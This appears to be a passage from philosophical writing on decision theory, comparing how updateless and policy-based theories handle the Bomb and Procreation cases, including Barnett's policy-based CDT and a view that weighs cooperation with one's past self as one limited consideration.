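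In Bomb, what the agent should do depends on what she sets aside. If she sets aside only the note and the sight of the bomb, she should take Left. If she keeps them, she should take Right. If she also sets aside her knowledge of how this predictor works, her answer depends on how likely she thought she was to meet a predictor who rewards the opposite choice. In Procreation, the son reaches the answer that makes him miserable by setting aside the fact that he exists. A theory of this kind needs a rule for what to set aside, and "whatever gives the best policy" doesn't help, because which policy counts as best depends on what has been set aside.

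Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes a policy-based form of CDT in which the agent likewise disregards certain observations, and counts this as a virtue when an agent has to give reliable assurances. Barnett also separates the question of what to program into an artificial agent from the question of what is ideally rational, which the argument over Bomb tends to merge. Someone programming an agent may dismiss a case because the agent will never meet it, but a theory of ideal rationality can't set the case aside for that reason. Counting all the situations is therefore a good answer to an engineer, for whom one failure in a trillion trillion is negligible, but a philosopher who asks what the agent should do in that one situation can fairly say that the count doesn't address the question.

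Treating cooperation with one's past self as a separate consideration suits the harder cases better than a strict updateless rule does, because a consideration can have limited weight. An agent might care enough about her earlier plans to give up a thousand dollars for them, but not her life. She would then pay the driver, leave the thousand, and take Right in Bomb. The predictor will foresee that choice too, so she will almost certainly find the bomb in Left and pay the $100.
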